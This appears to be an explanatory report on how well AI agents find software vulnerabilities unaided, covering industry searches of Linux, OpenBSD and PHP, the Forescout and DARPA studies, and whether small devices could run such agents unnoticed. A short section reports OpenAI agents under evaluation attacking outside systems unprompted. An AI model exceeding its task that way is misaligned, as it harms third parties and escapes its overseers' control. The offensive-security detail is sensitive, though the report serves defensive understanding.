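# Can AI systems find software vulnerabilities on their own, and how soon could they do it on small devices?

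## The question and the background it needs

Automated vulnerability discovery is the use of software to find security flaws in other software. Programs have done some of this for decades, and since about 2024 large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have done a growing share of it. As of December 2026, the best of them find previously unknown flaws in real, heavily examined software without human direction. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI set a group of AI agents to work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system under Android phones and much of the cloud. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the run found 948 flaws, each of which lets an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, and cost about $1.2 million in computing charges. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than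 29,000 candidate flaws over six months, of which people have reviewed about 6,000.

OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model in data centres, so it does not follow that a home router could do the same. The question in the title combines three questions: whether AI systems can discover flaws unaided, how much computing the work takes, and whether a small device could do that computing without its owner or the network's defenders noticing. Each needs its own evidence, since a yes to one settles little about the others. Any device with a network connection can send text to a model in a data centre and receive the answer, so the third question is hard only if the device must run the model itself.

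### What counts as finding a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. Suppose a program sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, to hold a visitor's name, but the programmer forgot to make it check the name's length. If a visitor types 40 letters, the program copies all 40, and the last 24 overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer. The program usually crashes, but someone who knows what is stored there may be able to choose the extra letters so that the program does something the programmer never intended. The programmer can fix the flaw by adding a line that checks the length before copying.

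Real cases can be almost as simple. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a language model found in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. According to a comment in the code, the kernel should reuse an existing buffer only if it is large enough, but the comparison below the comment was backwards. Apple shipped the bug in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

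Discovery means reporting a real vulnerability without being pointed to it. Validation means showing that a suspected vulnerability is real, usually by triggering it. In the example above, typing 40 letters and watching the crash would be enough. An exploit is a working procedure that uses the flaw to break security. It is often the hardest of the three to produce, because modern systems have defences that stop an attacker from using a crash to take control.

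OpenAI counted these stages separately in the Linux run, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports the numbers. Agents first narrowed the search to about 7% of the kernel's code, the part that matters for security and that users with few privileges can reach. Within 12 hours, a second group of agents had listed 2,308 suspected flaws there. Other agents then tried to trigger each one inside an isolated virtual machine, and in 30 hours they succeeded with 1,724. A last group built 1,169 exploits that gave full control, and OpenAI merged those with the same cause, leaving 948 distinct flaws. A reporter could fairly put any of these figures in a headline, though the largest is more than twice the smallest.

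A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once someone discloses a flaw, it can receive a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Bajaj and colleagues counted 48,244 new entries in 2025.

Precision and recall measure how good a search was. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the search reported. If a tool reports 100 flaws in a program and 75 are real, its precision is 75%. If the program contained 300 real flaws, its recall is 25%. In real software nobody knows the total number of flaws, so *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence led from the US standards institute NIST, grades systems on precision. To measure recall, researchers need a test in which they planted the flaws or already knew them. The Linux run's figure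 of 1,724 out of 2,308, or 74.7%, is only a rough measure of precision, because agents did the checking and a suspected flaw that they failed to trigger may still be real.

### What "autonomous" can mean

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. The plugin was on more than 40,000 websites. This suggests that finding vulnerabilities now requires little skill, but because the AI was helping a person, it isn't evidence that AI can find them on its own.

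Lbath and colleagues sort such cases by asking what part of the task remains with the human. Their scale has six levels, which they modelled on the levels of driving automation:

- A0: the system contributes nothing to the task.
- A1: it advises a person, who performs every action.
- A2: it carries out specific steps that a person lays down, such as drafting a fix for an alert from a scanner.
- A3: it plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck.
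- A4: it completes the task on a given target without any human intervention.
- A5: it also chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures.

Bajaj and colleagues give a good example of A3. Their agent spent two days trying to turn one Linux flaw into an exploit, but the same defence kept blocking it. A human expert found a way past the defence, and the agent then completed the exploit. OpenAI's October run would be at A4, since people chose the target and agents did the searching. OpenAI's security researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before anything went to the kernel's maintainers, but Lbath and colleagues do not lower a system's level for checks that come afterwards, because those checks are needed to find out whether the results were right. They also do not credit a system with a level at which most of its results are wrong.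 Otherwise a program that produced nothing but false alarms without human help would count as highly autonomous.

The scale measures human effort on a given target. It excludes the engineering that people put into the tools beforehand, which can be considerable. The level a small device would need depends on the scenario. A4 is enough if somebody gives the device a target and collects the results later. A device running unattended for weeks would need something closer to A5, where Lbath and colleagues so far place only systems inside the leading labs.

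### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units a few characters long. It produces each new token by processing the text so far with a very large set of stored numbers called parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so descriptions give both the total parameters and the active parameters, which are those used for a single token. A model might have 100 billion total parameters and 5 billion active ones. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how fast it can run on a given machine.

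Speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a device can move from its memory to its processor. Engineers can use quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, to reduce both the memory a model needs and the data the device must move, though the model's quality drops somewhat if they take it far.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The developers of most frontier models keep the parameters private and give customers access over the internet. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Unless parameters are stolen, only open-weight models can run on someone else's router or laptop, so the question about small devices is about open-weight models.

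By itself, a model only produces text. An agent is a model that works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the code, running a debugger or starting a test. Ordinary software, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input, and the model then proposes another action. The harness also feeds the model code and filters its findings.

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes one agent of this kind, which the company has since renamed Codex Security. The agent first reads a whole code repository and writes a threat model, an account of what the project has to protect. It then checks changes to the code against the threat model. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm. It also proposes a patch for a human to review.

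Results depend heavily on the harness as well as the model. Bajaj and colleagues found that agents did best when they followed a structured sequence of steps, and worse when they simply asked a model to find vulnerabilities in a program. Narrowing the scope beforehand and running the program afterwards reduced the number of false reports. If two models are tested in different harnesses, the difference in their results may therefore come mostly from the harnesses.

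### Small devices

"Small device" can mean anything from a sensor tag to a computer that runs a desktop. *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks* (Bormann, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, sorts devices into rough classes by memory. Memory is given in binary units, where a KiB is about a thousand bytes, a MiB about a million and a GiB about a billion.

| Device | Working memory | Processor and software | Sustained power |
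|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller | under 10 KiB to about 1,000 KiB | simple chip, too limited for Linux | microwatts to milliwatts |
| Router or camera running embedded Linux | 16 to 128 MiB | general-purpose chip | watts |
| Single-board computer | 0.5 to 1 GiB | general-purpose chip | watts |
| Smartphone | 1 to 4 GiB | general-purpose chip | watts |
| Laptop | 4 to 32 GiB | general-purpose chip | watts and up |

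These are typical values, and some high-end devices now exceed them. The Raspberry Pi, the best-known single-board computer, now comes with up to 16 GB of memory, as much as some laptops. Because memory varies so much among single-board computers, a claim about what one can run means little without the memory size. A desktop computer with a graphics card is better for this purpose than anything in the table, because the card has its own memory and moves data from it far faster than an ordinary processor can. Data-centre servers use many graphics chips together.

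Routers are also limited in storage. Bormann gives 4 to 16 MiB of flash memory for that class, so a larger model would not fit on the device. The harness needs space too. An agent that validates its findings has to run the target program somewhere, and a large program can demand more than the device was built to handle.

Small hardware doesn't gain capacity the way personal computers do. Bormann notes that makers of embedded chips tend to use technical progress to reduce cost and power consumption more than to increase computing ability. Routers are a partial exception. OpenWrt, a version of Linux for routers, once ran in 16 MiB of working memory, but current releases require 64 MiB and recommend 128 MiB.

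### Before language models

Machines were finding vulnerabilities unaided well before this recent work. The main method was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing scales well but tends to miss flaws that need an unusual combination of circumstances. Anyone reading the relevant line of Apple's kernel can easily see the backwards comparison, but Bajaj and colleagues judge that a fuzzer would have struggled to reach it. Static analysis examines code without running it. Symbolic execution works out mathematically which inputs would lead a program down a given path, which is precise but slow on large programs. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that his group at Carnegie Mellon University ran Mayhem, a system that used such methods, on all 37,391 programs in Debian, a distribution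 of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command prompt, at $21 per exploit. OpenAI's figure for 2026 is about $1,280 per exploit, on a far harder target. Brumley notes that the older systems looked only for the kinds of flaw that people had programmed them to look for.

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, publicly tested the approach in the Cyber Grand Challenge. DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) describes the final, in which seven machines attacked and defended software for almost ten hours in Las Vegas with no human help. The organisers wrote the programs for the event and put vulnerabilities in them, according to *House Rules* by Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018). Machines scored by proving flaws and by patching their own copies of the programs without slowing or breaking them,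 so the final ranking is a poor guide to skill at finding flaws. Davidson, whose team came second, writes in *A League of Extraordinary Machines* that Mayhem won despite ranking only sixth of the seven on offence. Fuzzing found 67% of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution the rest, though Brumley adds that the two often worked in relay. Together the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs, according to *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017). Mayhem then entered the human contest at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15, after leading some of the human teams for two of the three days.

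Each finalist had a rack of 64 server nodes. The supplier, Advanced HPC, lists two 2.5 GHz Xeon processors and 256 GB of memory for every node, which comes to 16 TB of memory a rack. Davidson gives the same memory figure for the runner-up, Xandra, along with 1,280 processor cores. GrammaTech, one of the partners behind Xandra, put the system's fuzzing rate at 1.8 million operations a second. A rack weighed about a ton and could draw 22 kilowatts, and the whole installation needed 250 kilowatts, more than the hotel could supply. Matching the memory of one rack would take about 130,000 of the best-equipped routers in Bormann's class.

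## Searches of real software by AI systems

The machines in DARPA's 2016 contest attacked programs that the organisers had written for the event. Since 2024, AI systems have found flaws in software that people depend on, including operating systems, web programming languages and the networking code inside medical devices. These discoveries are the most direct evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. They are much weaker evidence of how reliably AI finds them, because nobody knows how many flaws a search missed.

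### How a search runs

Teams divide and name the work differently, but most searches go through something like these five stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose where to look | the whole code base | a ranked list of files or functions | the flaw is in a file that ranks too low for anyone to examine |
| Form a suspicion | one file or function, with the code around it | a suspected flaw and a reason for it | the model misreads the code or overlooks the mistake |
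| Check whether outside input reaches it | the suspected flaw | a path from the outside to the flaw, or a rejection | the model misses a safety check elsewhere in the program |
| Run the program | the suspected flaw and a working copy of the program | a crash or other proof, or nothing | the test setup cannot recreate the right conditions |
| Sort the results | all the reports | a list of distinct, real flaws | one flaw counts twice, or the filter discards a real one |

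The first stage of a search saves money by choosing where agents look. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's searches begin with a model rating every file from 1 to 5. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5. Agents then work down the list, each starting from a different file so that they don't all report the same flaw. In OpenAI's Linux run, agents picked out 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines of code (Enter.co, *OpenAI*), so the run could not find flaws elsewhere in the kernel.

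An agent forms a suspicion by reading its part of the code and looking for a mistake, such as a missing length check. When Bajaj and colleagues searched Apple's kernel, they listed the modules and the common kinds of mistake, and had agents look for each kind in each module.

Agents can also guide older tools such as fuzzers. In the Linux kernel, the same team found a flaw that appears only when two parts of the networking code run at almost the same moment. Fuzzing had missed it for more than four years, partly because fuzzers stop spending time on code that no longer produces new results. An agent can identify related functions and direct the fuzzer to them, and with this kind of help the fuzzer produced a crash. The agent then found the cause without human help, after several hours and many failed attempts. The team has found around 200 distinct crashes in Linux with such methods, and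 more than 20 have CVE numbers so far.

A suspected flaw matters only if an outsider can send input that triggers it. The missing check on the 16-byte name buffer would do no harm if another part of the program had already cut every name to 15 letters. The agent therefore traces the faulty line back to where data enters the program, such as a network connection or an uploaded file. The agent can easily get this step wrong, because the line that makes the code safe may be in a file it never opened.

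Running the program settles many of these doubts. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program as soon as it accesses memory that it shouldn't. With its help, Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bug reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real, according to Carlini and colleagues. Much of that accuracy came from the tool. A weaker model with the same tool would presumably find fewer flaws, but its reports might be just as accurate.

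A program with a logic flaw does the wrong thing, such as letting someone log in without a password, but doesn't crash. Somebody therefore has to judge what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview is good at this, but they acknowledge that their near-perfect way of checking results doesn't work for these flaws.

Testing can also be hard on a small machine. APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an independent researcher's account of a search with Opus 4.6. The search found a previously unknown flaw in a widely deployed media framework, but the test environment had so little memory that the fault didn't appear at first. The researcher had to help before the system could trigger it reliably. An agent on a router would have far less memory.

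Other tests need a lot of preparation. To confirm one flaw in how Apple's kernel handles a complex network protocol, Bajaj and colleagues' agent had to write a program to act as the other end of the connection.

In the last stage, the harness merges duplicates and removes false alarms. Anthropic has a fresh agent judge whether each reported flaw is real and important. Even a successful exploit can be misleading, because it may use a different flaw from the one the agent was working on. In an early run on Linux, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 exploits that gave full control, but reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different unknown flaw, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the right flaw.

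### The first finds, 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, Google announced that its agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers had fixed the flaw in October, on the day Google reported it and before the faulty code reached an official release. Google's researchers had given the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and told it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. This is easier than searching a program from scratch, because the agent can use each change as a clue to the kind of mistake to look for.

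In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested how often OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw he had already discovered by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Heelan then gave o3 a larger piece of the same code, about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but its reports also included a second flaw that Heelan hadn't known about.

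This was a real discovery, though the model did only part of the work. Heelan explains in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that the model ran without an agent, a harness or access to tools. Heelan chose the code, and a person had to pick the real flaw out of many reports.

Repeated runs can make up for a low hit rate. If each run has an 8% chance of finding a flaw and the runs are independent, 50 runs have a 98% chance of finding it at least once. At 1% per run, 100 runs have a 63% chance. This approach is practical if runs are cheap and hits can be recognised automatically, as was the case in the 2026 searches.

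### Searches by the model developers

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the largest searches. Both sell the models they tested, which is a reason for some caution about how they present the results.

Anthropic's searches began on a modest scale, when its researcher Nicholas Carlini used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to search the Linux kernel. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Carlini had identified five vulnerabilities, one of them dating from 2003. A human still had to check hundreds of possible crashes.

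Results improved sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. A small team put each agent in an isolated environment with a copy of the program to be searched, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. In almost all cases the team did nothing more until the agent reported back, so these searches rank at A4 on the autonomy scale of Lbath and colleagues.

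One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone on the network crash any OpenBSD machine that answered an ordinary internet connection. The flaw combined two small mistakes, a missing check on one number and a comparison that gives the wrong answer when numbers are extremely far apart. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which of the thousand runs would find it.

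The team also searched FFmpeg, a library that most large video services rely on. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found multiple flaws, including a 16-year-old one that years of fuzzing had not triggered. The code used one number to mark a part of the picture as unassigned, and an ordinary counter could reach the same number, but only in a video that no normal camera or editor would produce. The team thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

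In FreeBSD, another operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote a working exploit for it. The flaw gave anyone on the internet full control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The agent worked through hundreds of files for several hours, with no human help after the first request. Bajaj and colleagues are less impressed by the exploit because FreeBSD's default setup lacks two standard defences, so an attacker needs little beyond the flaw. On Linux, which has stronger defences, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but it failed to exploit any of them remotely after several thousand scans. It did write several Linux exploits that require an existing account on the machine.

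In another experiment, Anthropic took about a thousand open-source projects and started one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters them. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity levels, a handful in the middle, and full control of ten programs. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, had each reached the mildest level between 150 and 175 times and the next about 100 times. More than nine in ten of Mythos Preview's runs ended without a crash, but many of these may not be failures, because developers fuzz these projects heavily and many of the entry points may have had nothing left to find.

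Anthropic claimed to have found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities, but in April outsiders could check very few of them because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1%. By then, hired experts had reviewed 198 reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. These figures measure only agreement on severity, and the model had already filtered the reports.

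Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some of the findings it kept secret. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the hash, so Anthropic can't change its claims afterwards. Until the release, nobody outside the company can tell whether the claims are right. Other researchers have since tried much smaller models on some of the flaws that Anthropic published.

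OpenAI's search of Linux in October was larger and better documented. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers the $1.2 million cost an upper limit because it expects better tools to make the process cheaper. The article also reports that the 948 flaws the search found don't, on their own, let anyone break in from the internet.

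Agents failed to trigger 584 of the 2,308 suspected flaws. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI itself attributes only 3% of these failures to mistakes in the model's analysis. If that is right, about 18 suspicions were plainly wrong, and the share of suspected flaws that were real was far higher than the 74.7% that agents triggered. That would be unusually high for a first pass over the code.

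Not all 948 flaws were zero-days. By the time OpenAI finished its analysis, ten days after the start, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of them, were preparing patches for another 43 and were publicly discussing a further 299. According to Infobae, the Linux community was doing this work on its own. An agent that finds a flaw without being told about it has still discovered it in a useful sense, and a separate report from someone else is good evidence that the flaw is real. But maintainers learned of fewer new flaws from the run than the total of 948 suggests.

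In OpenAI's earlier runs, GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 exploits of this kind in June. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 in July for $513,690, according to Enter.co, or about $3,100 each. The October run produced nearly six times as many for 2.4 times the cost, or about $1,280 each, even though Linux developers had spent the three months in between fixing flaws. Some of the improvement may have come from a better harness.

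OpenAI also compared its costs with prizes at hacking contests, which have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a Linux exploit of this type. At those prices, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. This range isn't very meaningful, because contests pay those prices for a few exploits and would hardly pay them for a thousand.

Google's kernelCTF programme is a better comparison. It pays outsiders for exploits against a version of Linux with fewer openings to attack. OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits for that version at a cost of $32,936. The programme had accepted 26 exploits of this type worldwide in 2026, but it had not accepted OpenAI's 21.

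### Security experts working with a model

On October 21, 2026, officials in several countries told website owners to fix two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that some owners took their sites offline until they had installed the fix, and that Wikipedia did the same with certain services.

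It is unclear how much the model contributed. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security start-up Calif found one of the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, while another security company, Wiz, found both independently. Sabin writes that researchers found them "partly" with an OpenAI model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers, with AI help, turned a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits in two weeks. In that account, at least some of the AI's help was with exploiting the bug, which involved steps that Wiz called exceptionally complex.

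Calif next found a flaw in Java, a programming language used in many banking, airline and government systems. The company used an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, and Java's owner, Oracle, released a patch on November 17, according to Volz and Freedman's *AI helps find major security bug in Java*. Soha's *Chỉ mất 3 giờ, AI tìm được lỗ hổng nghiêm trọng* reports that a Calif researcher needed about an hour to find the flaw and two more to develop a way to exploit it. The tokens cost less than $200.

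RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Cyber знайшла небезпечну вразливість Java* reports that journalists checked Calif's demonstration of the Java exploit, an attack on a widely used login system, and confirmed that it worked and took less than an hour. But people directed the search for the vulnerability. Calif's staff speak of a "centaur hacker", half human and half machine, and its chief executive does not know whether humans will remain useful for three more months or three more years.

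The security company Pixee (2026) reports that the firm Searchlight Cyber spent even less, about $25, when it used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a critical flaw in the code of WordPress, the website software.

The prices of $25 and $200 cover only successful searches, and failed searches usually go unreported. If a company runs 50 searches at $200 each and one of them finds a critical flaw, finding that flaw costs $10,000, plus the salaries of the people who chose the targets and read the false reports. The Java flaw could have taken far fewer or far more than 50 searches to find.

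### Ten networking stacks, with the false alarms counted

*Finding Critical Infrastructure Bugs with Off-the-Shelf AI*, a study by Forescout, a company that secures connected devices, is more useful than most because it includes the failures. It covers ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device exchange data over a network. Manufacturers of industrial controllers, medical devices and network equipment often build their products on the same few stacks, so one flaw can affect many products. Claude models that anyone can pay to use did the searching, and the small devices were only the targets.

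Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes how Forescout's researchers used records of their earlier investigations to create 32 scanning rules for mistakes such as copying more data than a buffer can hold. Ordinary code scanners applied the rules and flagged suspicious lines. AI agents then checked whether an attacker could reach each line and exploit the weakness. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw. Researchers could step in to guide this last step, so the study as a whole is closer to A3 than to A4.

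The system produced 362 findings, or 312 after Forescout removed duplicates. Testing and review confirmed 99 of those as real vulnerabilities, a precision of 32%. Sixty-six of the 99 were new, and Forescout rated about half of the new ones high or critical in severity. It reported 54 to the developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80, or roughly 15 minutes of validation for each of the 312 candidates. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* repeats Forescout's figure of $2.58 per finding, which is the $935 cost of inspecting the code divided by all 362 raw findings, including false alarms and duplicates. Including the tests that ran the software, the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. These figures leave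 out the experts' time. At $100 an hour, 80 hours of validation would cost $8,000, several times the bill for the models.

Forescout compares its 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier investigation, described in *Project Memoria*. That project ran for 18 months in all and found 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the 90 hours exclude the work of building the system and the scanning rules drew on years of manual research. Forescout had also already studied seven of the ten stacks. Still, the earlier investigations had found none of the 66 new flaws, and the AI probably saved a lot of time even after allowing for these differences.

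The study also gives a rare estimate of recall in real software. Forescout compared the results with 82 known vulnerabilities and found that the system had rediscovered 33 of them, or 40%. If it found unknown flaws at the same rate, its 66 new ones would be 40% of about 164, leaving about 100 undiscovered. The real number could well be higher, because the rules came from past flaws and were probably better at catching those than new kinds. The system did best on memory errors in code that handles network traffic. It had more trouble with logic and design problems, such as predictable values that should be random.

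For an attacker, 40% may be enough because a single good flaw can suffice, but a defender who wants to declare a device safe has to worry about the other 60%. There is no comparable figure for the campaigns by Anthropic and OpenAI, so nobody can say whether the 948 flaws are most of the exploitable ones within reach of Linux users or a small part of them.

### When the source code is missing

Most of these searches used source code, the form in which programmers write software. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and usually drops the comments, most names and much of the structure. Many manufacturers ship only the compiled version inside their devices. Before that version can be searched, a tool called a decompiler has to reconstruct something that resembles the source, and the result can contain errors. If it shows the wrong size for a buffer, for instance, the search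 could miss a real vulnerability or report one that doesn't exist.

In Forescout's study, automated inspection of compiled software cost about six times as much as inspection of source code and took about twice as long. The system still found seven device-specific flaws in the firmware of a discontinued wireless access point whose maker no longer exists, including an administrator password that the owner could not change.

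Anthropic has Mythos Preview reconstruct a program's source code and then search it for flaws, with the original program available so that an agent can check each suspected flaw against the real instructions. Carlini and colleagues report that this method uncovered flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone firmware, but none of these had been fixed or made public as of April. Bajaj and colleagues learned by accident that a model could find problems without a decompiler. They had told it to use one that wasn't running, so it switched to a basic tool that lists raw machine instructions and still found problems in the driver it was examining.

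False alarms are a bigger problem in this kind of search. The security company Finite State spent six months using language models to examine firmware from devices including routers, industrial controllers and car electronics. After a first round of sorting, its system had 802 possible flaws of one serious type, but the team could demonstrate only 68 of them, or about 8%. Some of the rest may be real, because firmware often depends on hardware that a test environment can only imitate, and that alone can make a test fail. Even so, a team that trusted the sorted list would have been badly misled. An AI system on a small device would probably have the same problem if it targeted other small devices.

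### Agents that searched unprompted

In all the searches above, people chose the target. In July 2026, without being asked, OpenAI agents under evaluation found previously unknown flaws in outside systems and used them. Choosing targets is part of what separates A5 from A4 on the autonomy scale of Lbath and colleagues. But one incident is not enough for an A5 rating, and it doesn't provide a success rate, because such incidents come to light only when the agents succeed.

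## Competitions and tests with known answers

To measure how many flaws an agent misses, test designers need a program whose flaws are already known. They either plant flaws in a working program or use an old version whose flaws have since become public.

Suppose researchers plant 50 flaws in a program and let an agent search it. The agent reports ten flaws, nine of which are on the researchers' list. Its precision is 90%, but its recall is only 18%, because it missed 41 of the 50. Without the list, a reviewer would see nine good reports out of ten and could easily conclude that few flaws remained. The tenth report needs checking, because it may be a false alarm or a real flaw that was there before the researchers planted theirs.

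### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest with planted flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 as a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Its results are dated, since the finalists used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but few other tests have been analysed as much. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the organisers' database and the code of all seven finalists.

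In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours, and teams could not touch them after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026). Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers put 63 flaws into 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, including the network analyser Wireshark. Of these flaws, 33 could be anywhere in a project. The other 30 were in a batch of recent changes that the systems were told to examine, which made the search much narrower. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, earned more for a patch that fixed it, and lost points for inaccurate submissions.

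The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these percentages. DARPA's corrected page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams identified, but it is a share of all 63. Teams patched 80% of the 54 they identified. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Andrew Carney, told the award ceremony that the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. Those figures were based on 70 planted flaws, a total the organisers later corrected to 63. A DARPA podcast still uses 70.

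The 86% also counts flaws found by any of seven systems. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, proved 43 distinct flaws, all of them real. Its recall was 68% if all 43 were planted flaws, and lower if some were not.

The 86% also doesn't measure what language models could do. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without AI on the parts of the programs that contained planted flaws. Under these favourable conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The finalists' systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, 15 of them in the batches of recent changes. Language models helped most when the rough location of a flaw was known, or when an input had to satisfy an awkward condition, such as a particular encoding. No system found the flaws behind several steps of encryption.

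Reliability explained much of the ranking. The compiled test programs for Wireshark alone took up about a terabyte of disk space, and two leading systems probably broke down when they reached those programs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have been enough to finish in the top three if they had kept running.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and credits the teams with 11 patches for such flaws. The projects' own developers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, but don't explain why their figures differ from DARPA's. Some disclosures were still incomplete when DARPA announced its total, which may account for part of the difference.

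DARPA's best-known cost figure, $152 per task, is easy to misread because Carney's slides count any scoring success as a task. That could be a triggered flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's report or a bundle of related findings. The seven teams spent $359,000, including only $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the total would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. Duplicates may explain much of the gap, since one failing system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

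The spending comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, that DARPA counted. That is a high estimate of the cost of one search, because seven teams searched the same code and also paid for patches. Team Atlanta spent about $2,400 for each flaw it proved.

Patches took 45 minutes on average, but a patch that stops the crash may still be wrong. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave two patching agents the planted flaws along with inputs that triggered them. Experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause.

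All seven teams published their systems, but outsiders could hardly use them because each depended on the contest's cloud setup. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted the winning system to run elsewhere and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity.

### Triggering a flaw from a description

Several AI developers publish scores on a test called CyberGym when they release a model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*CyberGym*, 2025) built the test from 1,507 flaws that Google's fuzzing service had found in 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the vulnerable code and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words on its type, cause and rough location. The agent must then write an input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.

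This is validation, since somebody else has already found the flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with the description and on 3.5% without it.

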